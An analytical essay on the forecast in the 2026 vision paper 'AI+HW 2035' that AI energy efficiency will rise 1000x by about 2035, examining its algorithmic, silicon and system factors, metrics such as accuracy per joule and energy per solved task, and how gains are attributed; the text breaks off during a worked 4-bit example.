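# A thousandfold gain in AI energy efficiency by 2035: its algorithmic, silicon and system-level parts, and how plausible they are

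## The forecast of 1000x and its three factors

The energy efficiency of artificial intelligence is the amount of useful work an AI system does per unit of energy. In March 2026, Deming Chen, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and 29 colleagues from universities, chip companies and AI companies published *AI+HW 2035*. This vision paper is about developing AI models together with the hardware ("HW") that runs them. Chen and his colleagues forecast that AI would become 1000 times more efficient within about ten years. Their suggested route combines gains of roughly 10x from algorithms and models, 20x from silicon and 5x from whole systems.

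### Joules, operations and tokens

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A device that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses 3.6 million joules, or one kilowatt-hour, the unit used on electricity bills. In the forecast, efficiency concerns energy use rather than power draw. A chip that draws twice the watts of another but finishes the same task in a quarter of the time uses half the energy, so it is more efficient.

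An operation is a single arithmetic step, usually the multiplication or addition of two numbers. A large language model performs billions of them for each token, a word or part of a word that serves as its unit of input and output. Chip makers often quote operations per second per watt, which is the same as operations per joule because a watt is a joule per second. Arithmetic uses only part of the energy, and Chen and colleagues estimate that moving numbers between memory and processor uses far more than calculating with them.

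Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it over large amounts of data. Inference is using the trained model to answer requests. Both usually run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A data centre houses thousands of accelerators, along with the memory, networks, power supplies and cooling they need, which also use electricity.

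The energy needed for one answer depends on how many operations the model performs, how much energy each operation uses on the chip, and how much energy the rest of the system wastes. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 joules today. A better model that needs a tenth of the operations reduces this to 100 joules, silicon that is 20 times more efficient reduces it to 5, and reducing waste in the rest of the system cuts it by another factor of five, to 1. Because the factors multiply, a shortfall in any of them reduces the total gain by the same proportion. If silicon improves by 10x instead of the planned 20x, the total gain is 500x.

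### The workshop and the prediction

The paper grew out of a workshop of the same title sponsored by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research in science and engineering. According to the award record, the NSF's *Conference*, Chen was the principal investigator and the $100,000 grant was for developing a ten-year research roadmap for AI and hardware. The paper brings together the views that each co-author presented at the workshop, so it is a statement of expert opinion rather than a technical study with measurements or modelling.

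The 1000x figure began as a goal and later became a forecast. In an interview with HiPEAC, a European network of computer-architecture researchers, Chen described the paper, then still in preparation, as a roadmap towards a 1000x improvement (*While AI-assisted hardware design is far from a solved problem*). Co-author Kailash Gopalakrishnan, chief technology officer of the chip start-up EnCharge AI, had already used the number in the title of his workshop slides, *The 1000X Play for 2035?* (2025), which covered what had driven past gains and what might drive the next ones. Others used the same number. The slides on Google's TPUs in the Compute Energy Nexus Workshop's *Towards Ultra Scale Energy Efficiency* (2025) include the question "How do we get 1000x more efficient?", and the US Department of Energy had set a goal of more than 1000x for microelectronics, though over two decades (Kaarsberg,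 2024).

*AI+HW 2035* treats 1000x as both a goal and a prediction. The abstract defines success in ten years as a 1000x gain. The prediction comes much later, in a list of questions and answers on applications and society, where Chen and colleagues discuss whether such a gain is realistic within a decade. They predict 100x in 5 years with "high confidence" and 1000x in 6 to 10 years with "moderate confidence", but attach no probabilities to either phrase. They then give the approximate factors of 10x, 20x and 5x as "a viable path" to 1000x, so a different mix with the same product would also fulfil the prediction.

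### What the factors contain

The paper describes each factor in only a few words. The table below gives those words, a plain-language interpretation, and the annual rate, which is the constant yearly factor that compounds to the multiplier in ten years.

| Factor | Wording in *AI+HW 2035* | In plain words | Multiplier | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | "algorithm and model optimization" | Fewer operations and less data movement for the same result | 10x | 1.26x |
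| Silicon | "silicon utilization and advances" | Less energy for each operation and each transfer of data, on chips that stand idle less | 20x | 1.35x |
| Systems | "system-level efficiency" | Less waste in software, networks, power supply and cooling | 5x | 1.17x |
| Together | | | 1000x | 2.0x |

Chen and colleagues do not assign particular techniques to each factor, but a table elsewhere in the paper lists candidates. The algorithmic ones include sparse models, which skip part of the calculation; pruning, which removes parameters that matter little; and quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. They also emphasise distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. They say that models 10 to 100 times smaller could be equally capable "with a focus on selected application domains", but they do not limit the factor of 10 to such domains.

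Candidate improvements in silicon include accelerators specialised for low precision and sparse models, and memory stacked on top of the processor or packed closely beside it. Others are compute-in-memory, which performs arithmetic where the numbers are stored, and optical links in place of electrical ones. System-level efficiency would cover the compilers that translate a model into instructions for a chip, the software that distributes work, the network between chips, power delivery, liquid cooling and the management of a whole fleet of data centres.

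The three factors overlap. Low precision saves energy only if the chip has circuits for short numbers and the model still works when it uses them, so the table lists it under both accelerators and algorithms. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a real workload achieves, is a bigger problem. As worded, the paper includes it in the 20x for silicon. Yet Chen and colleagues attribute today's low utilisation, 5 to 20% in real deployments, in large part to software that lags behind the chips, which would seem to belong in the system-level 5x. They give no rule for keeping the factors separate, and if the same improvement is counted in both, the product is too high.

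The relative sizes are also open to question. Chen and colleagues write that algorithmic innovation has historically brought gains that "rival or exceed" those from hardware scaling, and that 1000x will require algorithms that redefine what computation is necessary. Yet their split gives silicon twice the multiplier of algorithms. Gopalakrishnan doubts two of the traditional sources of silicon gains. He sees little room left in low precision outside niche cases, and expects limited or no energy improvement from transistors below 2 nanometres (an industry label for a manufacturing generation). He looks instead to analog in-memory computing (his own company's product), memory packaged more tightly with the processor, and lower-energy communication between chips. If he is right, most of the 20x for silicon would have to come from new chip designs and packaging, with little help from smaller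 transistors.

### A fast first half

A multiplier *M* reached in *n* years corresponds to an annual rate of *M* to the power 1/*n*. For 1000x in ten years, the rate is 2.0x, a doubling every year. For 100x in five years, it is 2.5x, a doubling about every nine months. If the forecast reaches 1000x at ten years, only 10x remains for the second five, so the rate slows to 1.6x a year, a doubling about every 18 months.

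Two of the three tenfold steps to 1000x fall in the first five years. That period therefore requires faster growth than the second five years, although the confidence levels make the five-year figure look like the modest part of the forecast. The gains must also come from technology that is already close to production. For the next two to five years, Chen and colleagues expect specialised accelerators, wider connections to fast memory, chips assembled from several smaller dies, better compilers and small models on devices. They place the broader adoption of compute-in-memory, optical links within and between chips, dense 3D integration and transistor materials beyond today's silicon technology in years six to ten. These later technologies would therefore be needed only for the last 10x.

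The growth rate and the confidence in the forecast may both drop over time because the early gains could come from removing waste that engineers already know how to remove, while the later gains depend on inventions that may not work. But Chen told HiPEAC that hardware platforms evolve over years, while AI models evolve over months. A chip design that exists only as a laboratory demonstration in 2026 has little time to reach data centres in volume by 2031, so the early gains depend largely on software and on products already in development.

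The paper splits only the 1000x into factors, not the 100x, so the contribution of each factor to the 100x is unknown. If all three sped up in the same proportion, they would reach about 4.6x for algorithms, 7.4x for silicon and 2.9x for systems after five years, and silicon would have to improve by 1.49x a year instead of the 1.35x in the table. At the other extreme, algorithms and systems could achieve their full ten-year gains of 10x and 5x in the first five years. Silicon would then only need to double by year five, but it would have to supply the remaining 10x afterwards, with no further gains from the other two.

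The slowdown also depends on when the gain reaches 1000x, which is predicted to take six to ten years. At a steady 2.5x a year, it would take seven and a half years, with no slowdown. Reaching 1000x in year six, after 100x in year five, would require a tenfold improvement in a single year. Six years is therefore implausible, and the annual rates used here assume ten.

An advantage of so steep a start is that the forecast can be proved wrong early. At 2.5x a year, the gain after two years should be about 6x, large enough to detect if researchers know what to measure.

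### What the forecast leaves open

Chen and colleagues propose measuring the gain as intelligence per joule, essentially the useful output of an AI system divided by the energy it uses, but they leave out most of the details needed to measure it.

The forecast has no stated base year. The title refers to 2035, but the workshop grant dates from 2025 and the paper from 2026, so the "ten years" may end in 2035 or 2036. If efficiency doubles every year, that one-year difference changes the gain by a factor of two.

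Chen and colleagues also don't specify a workload. Their prediction gives a single number for training and inference, although they say elsewhere that the two have fundamentally different requirements and need separate design targets. Any average across the two depends on their shares, which are disputed. *AI+HW 2035* predicts that most real-world inference in 2035 will come from small models in robots, vehicles and other machines, whereas *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) argues that training will probably remain a very large part of AI's energy use because developers keep competing to update their models.

 

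Chen and colleagues also set no accuracy that the future system has to match. A thousandfold gain at fixed capability would mean doing the same tasks equally well with a thousandth of the energy. They expect work to move from frontier models in the cloud to specialised models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Comparing a large general model of 2025 with a small specialised one of 2035 would show a very large gain, but part of it would come from giving up abilities that the task does not need. Whether that part should count depends on how the gain is defined, which the paper does not settle.

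It is also unclear whether the forecast refers to the best new system or to the average of all systems in operation, including those with chips that are several years old. Chen and colleagues predict a 100x gain in five years and, on the next page, a US power shortage within five years. Both predictions could hold, but if the average system became 100 times more efficient, the amount of AI work would have to grow more than a hundredfold for AI to draw more power than before. Far less growth would be enough if only the newest systems improved that much.

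*AI+HW 2035* gives no calculation or citation for the 10x, 20x and 5x, and its trend charts plot model size, accuracy and time, but not energy. A group of experts that included the *AI+HW 2035* participants Jason Cong, Azalia Mirhoseini and Sophia Shao arrived at quite different numbers by similar means. Over dinner in San Francisco in April 2026, the group conjectured 50x from algorithms and 50x from systems and hardware in only five years (Computer Architecture Today, 2026).

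### "More than 100x" in ten years

The same paper has a second ten-year goal that is hard to reconcile with the first. In the chapter on algorithms, Chen and colleagues define success as more than 100x "end-to-end energy efficiency" and sustained utilisation of at least 60% across a computing cluster. If this is the whole gain, 100x in ten years is 1.6x a year. They also predict 100x for year five with high confidence, so the same figure would be an oddly low goal for year ten.

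The 1000x forecast doesn't strictly contradict the 100x goal, because a 1000x gain would exceed it. The goal may also leave out the algorithmic factor. Silicon and systems together give 20 × 5 = 100, and the sources of gains that Chen and colleagues list for the goal are mostly of these two kinds: computing in or near memory, stacked memory, and automated tuning and scheduling of entire fleets. A further 10x from better models would then bring the total to 1000x.

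The arithmetic fits this reading almost too well, but the wording counts against it. "End-to-end" normally means that everything is included, and the listed sources of the gain include "locality-first algorithms", which keep data close to where the chip uses it. The workshop's breakout groups may simply have discussed these topics separately and never reconciled their numbers. For anyone checking the forecast, the difference is a factor of ten. A system that is 150 times more efficient in 2035 would meet the goal in the algorithms chapter but fall far short of the headline figure.

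## How intelligence per joule is measured

Chen and colleagues define intelligence per joule only in words, as "meaningful capability, insight, or task performance per unit of energy". Measuring it requires a set of tasks, a rule for what counts as success, and a decision about which equipment's energy to include. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues made these choices in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025, since revised) for models small enough to run on a laptop or workstation. Their study comes close to a measured history of the quantity in the forecast, although it covers only inference.

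### Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule

Saad-Falcon and colleagues define their measures for one model running on one accelerator, and average each quantity over all the queries in a test:

- Accuracy per watt = mean accuracy ÷ mean power
- Accuracy per joule = mean accuracy ÷ mean energy per query, where energy is power × time
- Perplexity per joule = 1 ÷ (mean perplexity × mean energy per query)

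Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its mean is the share of correct answers. Power is the average draw in watts during the query, and time runs until the answer is complete.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it assigned to the *n* tokens that actually followed, perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*). A model that assigned each of those tokens a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so it belongs in the denominator of a measure of intelligence per joule.

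Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8 and answers 70% of questions correctly. An old chip draws 500 watts and takes 10 seconds per answer, so each answer uses 5,000 joules. A new chip draws the same power but takes 5 seconds, so each answer uses 2,500 joules.

| Measure | Old chip | New chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per watt | 0.70 ÷ 500 = 0.0014 | 0.70 ÷ 500 = 0.0014 | None |
| Accuracy per joule | 0.70 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00014 | 0.70 ÷ 2,500 = 0.00028 | 2x |
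| Perplexity per joule | 1 ÷ (8 × 5,000) = 0.000025 | 1 ÷ (8 × 2,500) = 0.00005 | 2x |

A chip that answers twice as fast at the same power and accuracy halves the energy per answer, but its accuracy per watt does not change. The two measures can also rank systems in opposite orders. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one model, MiniMax-M2.5, on 80 multi-step tasks in a computer terminal. An Apple M4 Max, a chip for personal computers, drew 295 watts and took 22.3 seconds per query, while a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs drew 1,151 watts and took 2.0 seconds. Accuracy was similar, at 37.5% for the Apple chip and 39.7% for the Nvidia server. The Apple chip had 3.7 times the accuracy per watt, but the Nvidia server had 3.0 times the accuracy per joule. Accuracy per watt is useful for devices with limited power supply or cooling, but accuracy per joule is the relevant measure for a forecast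 about energy.

### Gains of 5.3x and 18x

The study tested more than 20 local models on eight accelerators. It defined local models as those with at most 20 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. The test set of over a million queries combined 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and two smaller academic benchmarks. Answers to the reasoning and academic questions counted as correct if they matched a reference answer. Answers to the chat prompts counted as correct if another language model rated them at least as good as those of a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Each accelerator handled one query at a time, so the results exclude the large energy savings from processing queries in batches. The energy readings covered only the accelerator.

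To track progress, Saad-Falcon and colleagues paired each year's best local model with what they considered the best local accelerator. The last row below is the average power, calculated from their figures by dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Accelerator | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
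| Accuracy | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |
| Implied power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3x, which the paper splits into 3.1x from models and 1.7x from hardware. The 3.1x is the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%, and the 1.7x matches the fall in power from 293 to 171 watts. In effect, the split credits models with the whole change in accuracy and hardware with the whole change in power.

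But a model also affects how much power a chip draws. On the same M4 Max, the results for four Qwen3 models all imply about 352 watts, twice as much as for GPT-OSS-120B. If GPT-OSS-120B had drawn that much, accuracy per watt would have risen 2.6x instead of 5.3x, and the hardware would have appeared to get worse. The 1.7x is therefore weak evidence of how much chips improved.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an 18x gain in accuracy per joule, with about 3.1x from models and 5.9x from hardware. The contribution of models stays the same because accuracy is still the numerator. The contribution of hardware grows because energy is power multiplied by time, and newer accelerators, with faster memory and dedicated circuits for AI arithmetic, finish sooner. The 5.3x gain comes from the workstation and desktop chips in the table, while the 18x gain comes mostly from data-centre GPUs such as the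 A100 and H200, so the different machines may explain part of the gap. If both results had come from the same machines, a 1.7x fall in power and a 5.9x fall in energy would mean that answers came about 3.5 times faster.

The two gains also cover different periods. The accuracy-per-watt gain runs from 2023 to 2025, which the paper describes as two years. The 18x gain in accuracy per joule covers 16 months, according to the figure that shows it and the appendix, which dates the measurements from April 2024 to August 2025. The annual rates are therefore 2.3x for accuracy per watt and 8.7x for accuracy per joule. The paper's introduction presents the 18x as the per-joule version of the same result, but spreading it over two years would cut its annual rate to 4.2x.

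The two-year comparison also includes about five years of chip development, because the Quadro RTX 6000, which represents 2023, has a data sheet from March 2019. Nvidia published the data sheet for its successor, the RTX 6000 Ada, in February 2023.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Both annual rates exceed the 2.0x that the forecast needs, but they can't continue in the same way, because accuracy is already 71.3% and can rise at most 1.4x on the same test before reaching 100%. Even with perfect answers, a 1000x gain in accuracy per joule would require about 713 times less energy per query. Better models contributed 3.1x by answering more questions correctly, but nearly all of their future contribution would have to come from answering the same questions with less energy.

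Accuracy is also a crude numerator when scores are below the ceiling. An improvement from 98% to 99.8% removes nine errors in ten, which may decide whether anyone can rely on the system, but with the same energy use it raises accuracy per joule by less than 2%. Random guessing, meanwhile, can score very well because it uses so little energy. MMLU-Pro, one of the academic benchmarks, offers ten options per question, so a program that picks at random gets about 10% right. If each guess used a thousandth of a joule, the program's accuracy per joule would be over two million times that of GPT-OSS-120B on the M4 Max.

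Real models show a milder version of this problem. On the same server, MiniMax-M2.5 solved 16.4% of GAIA, a set of multi-step assistant tasks, and Qwen3-30B solved 8.6%. But Qwen3-30B had almost four times the accuracy per joule, because it used about a seventh of the energy.

Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Saad-Falcon and colleagues identified 134 reasoning problems, about 95% of which local models still failed in 2025, so accuracy on these could rise about 20x. But the formula doesn't specify how many easy questions a hard one is worth, so results on a harder test form a separate series and can't be combined with those on an easier one into a single 1000x gain.

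Perplexity has limited room to improve as well, because it cannot fall below 1 and no model can predict ordinary text perfectly. It also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) try to avoid test scores by counting the bits of information per joule that a system learns about its environment or can use to control that environment. They acknowledge that the results are relative to a benchmark, so this approach does not provide a universal scale either.

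The numerator can also be money. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) measured net value per joule on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. A task's value is the time a human expert needed for it multiplied by the median wage in that occupation. An AI system earns this value if an AI judge rates its work at least as good as the expert's, and nothing otherwise. Net value per joule is the value earned minus the cost of running the system, divided by the energy used. This measure has no fixed ceiling, since harder tasks can be worth more.

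The measured value depends heavily on what the AI output is compared with. When Zeinali and colleagues compared the same outputs with the work of experts who had used AI themselves, the net value per joule of GLM 5.2 fell by 70%, although the model and its energy use had not changed. Over ten years, as more experts use AI, the measured value of a given AI output could fall for the same reason. The measure also favours well-paid occupations and tasks that experts do slowly.

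### Tokens, solved tasks and trusted solutions

Tokens per joule is simpler because it doesn't require judging the answers. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* recommends the equivalent measure, token output for a given amount of power, and says it "can't be gamed". This measure is sensible for a company that sells tokens, but longer answers can easily inflate it without doing more useful work.

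Tokens per joule can improve even when a batch of requests uses more energy in total. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) model the energy of a batch as *E* = *F* + *N* × *S*, where *F* is the fixed energy used for work such as reading the prompts, *N* is the number of tokens in each answer, and *S* is the energy of generating one more token for every request in the batch. Longer answers spread *F* over more tokens. In a test with 16 requests to a small Llama model, they increased the answers from 10 to 512 tokens. Energy per token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, a tenfold improvement in tokens per joule, but total energy rose fivefold, from 1,190 to 5,930 joules. From the two totals, *F* is about 1,100 joules and *S* is about 9.4 joules.

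*Position: LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) recommends making joules per token a standard metric and reporting accuracy, latency, utilisation and data-centre overhead with it for context.

Energy per solved task avoids rewarding verbosity. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, compared it with energy per token on 29 coding and data tasks. An agent here is a model that works in several steps, calling software tools and revising its work. They ran the same models with parameters stored in 4 and in 8 bits, and broke down the energy as follows:

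Energy per solved task = energy per token × tokens per solved task × (total energy ÷ energy of the model's own responses)

The last term accounts for tools and waiting time. On average, the 4-bit versions used 6 to 16% less energy per token. But on some tasks they needed more attempts or longer ones, and in the worst case they used 3.5 times as much energy per solved task. In one database query, the 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token but needed 59% more tokens. Its last term was 6% lower, so it used 0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 ≈ 1.29 times as much energy overall. A chip or a number format can therefore use less energy per token but more per solved task.

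Energy per solved task also includes the energy used by failed attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, there are on average (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* failed attempts for each success. That is one failure per success at a success rate of one half, and three at one quarter. Apart from differences in what counts as energy use, the measure is the reciprocal of accuracy per joule.

In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) use a similar formula for joules per correct answer: joules per token × tokens per answer ÷ accuracy. They applied it to 19 online services offering GPT-OSS-120B and found a 6.2x spread. They had no access to the data centres, so they estimated energy from the chips' rated power, assumptions about utilisation and observed speed. This makes the spread much less certain than a measured one, but the number format and serving software clearly affect joules per correct answer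 even when the model's name stays the same.

Energy per solved task is the inverse of accuracy per joule, so it also favours guessing that uses little energy. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy and Tyagi, 2026) gives a more realistic example. With the model Qwen3, an agent used 368.5 kilojoules on a set of goals and achieved all of them. A simpler, linear workflow used 31.4 kilojoules, 26% of which went to goals it got wrong. The linear workflow used far less energy per success, but it can't replace the agent if every result has to be right.

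The remedy is to set a minimum quality first, for example by requiring that a system solve 95% of a set of tasks, and then compare the energy use of the systems that qualify. This excludes systems that merely guess, and it lets the measure keep improving even though accuracy can't exceed 100%, because all further progress appears as lower energy use. The cutoff is a weakness, because a system that solves 94.9% of the tasks gets no credit, while one that solves 99.9% gets no more than one that solves 95.1%.

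Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, propose "joules per trusted solution" for scientific computing, where AI is increasingly used alongside numerical simulation. They mean the total energy needed to produce a scientifically meaningful answer, or to train a model to an acceptable quality. They prefer this to peak arithmetic speed, which leaves out the energy of moving data, so a machine with a high peak speed can still use a lot of energy per result. Their measure also depends on who checks the answers, because laxer checks let more solutions qualify and so lower the energy per solution, even if the solutions are no better. Careful checking can also use energy, which Abkin and colleagues, for instance, exclude from their figures.

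### Public benchmarks in 2026

Several public benchmarks measure the energy of inference, but none of their main measures combines energy with the quality of the answers. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Chung, Ma and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier leaderboard for reporting energy per token, which doesn't account for some models giving much longer answers. Version 3.0 of their own leaderboard, announced in February 2026, added reasoning tasks and Nvidia's B200 GPU (The ML.ENERGY Newsletter, *Release*, 2026). The AI Energy Score leaderboard awards stars for low energy use. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a tool for measuring energy use across a wide range of systems, and the industry benchmark MLPerf Power compares hardware under controlled conditions.

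| Benchmark | Main measure | Equipment included | What distorts the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML.ENERGY | Energy per token or per response | GPU | Wrong answers count the same as right ones |
| AI Energy Score | Energy per 1,000 queries | GPU | Very weak models rank highest |
| TokenPowerBench | Energy per token or per response | From the GPU alone to a whole rack | Quality does not count; its developers plan to add it |
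| MLPerf Power | Energy of a system running a set workload | Whole system, with an external meter | Better hardware counts, but more capable models do not |

AI Energy Score most clearly shows the problem with measuring energy use but not quality. The models at the top of its text-generation ranking include distilgpt2, a compressed version of a 2019 model, which uses only 1.31 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, or 4.7 joules per query, but cannot do most of what people now ask of a language model.

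Prices are also a poor substitute for energy measurements. Zeinali and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B and GLM 5.2 cost nearly the same per task and took about the same time, but GPT-OSS-120B used 68% less energy. Cost depends mainly on how long the user occupies the hardware, while energy also depends on how much power the hardware draws during that time.

### Fixed capability and the frontier

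To measure the gain at fixed capability, let *E*(*Q*, *t*) be the least energy per task that any system available in year *t* needs to reach quality *Q*. The gain from 2025 to 2035 is *E*(*Q*, 2025) ÷ *E*(*Q*, 2035). Frontier efficiency instead compares the most capable system of each year, which may do more per joule or just use more joules. For training, the fixed-capability measure is the energy needed to train a model to a given score.

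*Intelligence per Watt* mixes the two because it tracks the best local model each year. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 16 Pro. It answered 38% of a smaller set of queries correctly, well above the 23% scored by the best local model of 2023. It drew 9.5 watts for 36.8 seconds, or about 350 joules per query. GPT-OSS-120B on the M4 Max used about 17,000 joules per query and was 71% accurate. The query sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that matching the best local accuracy of 2023 took about a fiftieth as much energy in 2025 as reaching that year's best. Tracking only the best model each year misses most of this saving.

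Frontier models can use more energy per query even as chips improve. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the extra tokens increase the energy per request, according to Michigan Engineering (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that the AI Energy Score project tested 1,000 prompts and found such models used 30 times more energy on average than models without reasoning or with it switched off. That increase would more than cancel a 20x gain in silicon efficiency. Reasoning improved the answers to some of those prompts but was unnecessary for others.

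Zeinali and colleagues found a similar trade-off in professional work. GLM 5.2 produced the most value of the five models they tested. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, produced 56% as much net value with 23% of the energy, or about 2.5 times as much net value per joule. If users always move to the most capable model, they give up part of each efficiency gain for better results.

A gain of 1000x is therefore much more plausible at fixed capability than at the frontier, but even at fixed capability the gain depends on the level of quality. It can be very large for easy tasks, because a tiny model may soon be enough for them. If no system could do a task in 2025, *E*(*Q*, 2025) is undefined, and so is the gain. Any test of the forecast has to use tasks that 2025 systems could already do, which excludes much of what people will want from AI in 2035.

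### The measurement boundary

The measurement boundary determines which equipment and periods count towards the energy total. Abkin and colleagues cite a measurement on a server running an agent in which GPU readings left out 41 to 45% of the system's energy. Other components, such as the processor that runs the agent's tools, used that energy. Networks, power conversion and cooling outside the server also use energy.

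If the measurement boundary excludes equipment whose energy use falls more slowly, the gain looks too large. Suppose a task uses 600 joules in the accelerator and 400 in the rest of the server, and the accelerator becomes 20 times more efficient. The accelerator's energy falls to 30 joules, but if the other components still use 400, the server's total falls only from 1,000 to 430 joules, a gain of 2.3x. The real gain would probably lie between 2.3x and 20x, since a faster accelerator also shortens the time the other components run. Data-centre overhead affects the gain only if it changes as a percentage of the server's energy. If it adds 20% both before and after, it cancels out of the ratio.

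The measurement boundary must also stay the same over time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the whole card, including its memory, for Nvidia hardware, but only the part of the chip that does graphics and AI work for Apple hardware. They consider the two comparable, but their 2025 system is an Apple chip and their earlier ones are Nvidia cards, so part of the 1.7x gain from hardware may reflect the narrower reading.

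The result also depends on which periods are measured. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), which uses the ML.ENERGY method, measures energy per token while the GPU is at full load, so it excludes idle machines. Abkin and colleagues leave out the energy used to load a model into memory, because a server normally loads it once for many tasks. Google's accounting for Gemini includes idle machines and cooling.

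These choices matter particularly for the factor of 5 that Chen and colleagues expect from whole systems. Better cooling, more efficient power delivery and fewer idle machines would hardly affect a reading taken at a busy accelerator. A study that measures only there could miss much of the system-level gain and overstate the effect of better silicon on total energy.

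## How a gain is split into factors

Chen and colleagues multiply 10x, 20x and 5x to get 1000x. This is legitimate only if the three numbers describe separate parts of one ratio. Suppose a system completes *T* tasks with *N* operations. Its accelerators use *C* joules, and everything inside the measurement boundary, including the accelerators, uses *E* joules. Then:

*T* ÷ *E* = (*T* ÷ *N*) × (*N* ÷ *C*) × (*C* ÷ *E*)

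*N* and *C* each appear once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so they cancel. In words:

Tasks per joule = tasks per operation × operations per joule of chip energy × chip energy as a share of total energy

This is an identity, so it holds for any system. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer. Chips that perform 2 × 10¹¹ operations per joule would use 500 joules for that answer. If the chips account for half of all the energy, the system uses 1,000 joules per answer, or 0.001 tasks per joule. The identity gives the same result: 10⁻¹⁴ × (2 × 10¹¹) × 0.5 = 0.001.

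Dividing the equation for 2035 by the one for 2025 shows that the gain in tasks per joule is the product of the gains in tasks per operation, operations per joule and the chip share. These gains must all refer to the same tasks on the system as it really runs. Peak efficiency from a data sheet can't be used, because a working chip also uses energy while it waits for data.

### Where the forecast's factors fit

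The algorithmic 10x corresponds roughly to tasks per operation, the silicon 20x to operations per joule, and the system-level 5x to the chip share. Some typical improvements do not fit this split neatly.

| Improvement | Factor in the forecast | Term that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model with the same accuracy | Algorithms | Tasks per operation |
| 4-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones | Algorithms and silicon | Operations per joule |
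| Memory closer to the processor | Silicon | Operations per joule |
| Better compilers and scheduling | Systems | Mostly operations per joule |
| Fewer idle machines | Systems | Chip share, or operations per joule if idle chips count as chip energy |
| Better cooling and power delivery | Systems | Chip share |

Of the system-level improvements, only those in cooling and power delivery count entirely toward the chip share. That share can't exceed 1, so for lower overheads alone to deliver the system-level 5x, chips would have to use no more than a fifth of the energy today. Much of the 5x therefore has to come from software that keeps chips busy, which raises operations per joule, the same term that the 20x for silicon raises. If a chip maker measures the 20x on a well-tuned workload and a software team then claims 3x for the tuning, multiplying the two counts the tuning twice.

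Algorithms can also raise operations per joule. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model does no less arithmetic per token, and it wastes some on drafts it rejects. The technique saves energy because the large model reads its parameters from memory less often. Most people would call this an algorithmic improvement, but a count of operations would show no gain or a small loss.

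### Logarithmic shares

Because the factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to compare their sizes. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the share of a factor *m* in a total gain *M* is log *m* ÷ log *M*. For the forecast, the shares are:

- Algorithms: log 10 ÷ log 1000 = 33%
- Silicon: log 20 ÷ log 1000 = 43%
- Systems: log 5 ÷ log 1000 = 23%

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. A gain of 1000x is almost exactly ten doublings, of which algorithms supply 3.3, silicon 4.3 and systems 2.3.

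The logarithmic share of algorithms is 33% whether they improve before or after silicon and systems, but the joules they save depend on the order. If a task takes 1,000 joules and algorithms improve first, they save 900 joules. If they improve last, only 10 joules are left, and the same tenfold improvement saves 9. Dividing each multiplier by the sum of all three is also misleading, because it gives some credit even to a factor of 1x, which changes nothing. By that method, silicon would get 20/35, or 57%, of the credit.

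### Four-bit arithmetic and the order of attribution

Logarithmic shares do not depend on the order of the improvements only if each improvement has the same effect with or without the others. Low precision violates this condition because a chip with circuits for short numbers brings the largest gain when the model uses such numbers. The invented figures below show a model's energy per task before and after conversion from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. Only the new chip has 4-bit circuits.

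| | 16-bit model | 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 1,000 J | 500 J |
| New chip | 400 J | 100 J |

On the old chip, conversion halves the energy because there is less data to move, although the arithmetic still runs at 16 bits. On the new chip, conversion cuts the energy by a factor of four. Both changes together bring a gain of 10x, but the credit depends on which comes first:

- If the model changes first, it gets 2x (1,000 to 500 joules) and the chip gets 5x (500 to 100).
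- If the chip changes first, it gets 2.5x (1,000 to 400 joules) and the model gets 4x (400 to 100).

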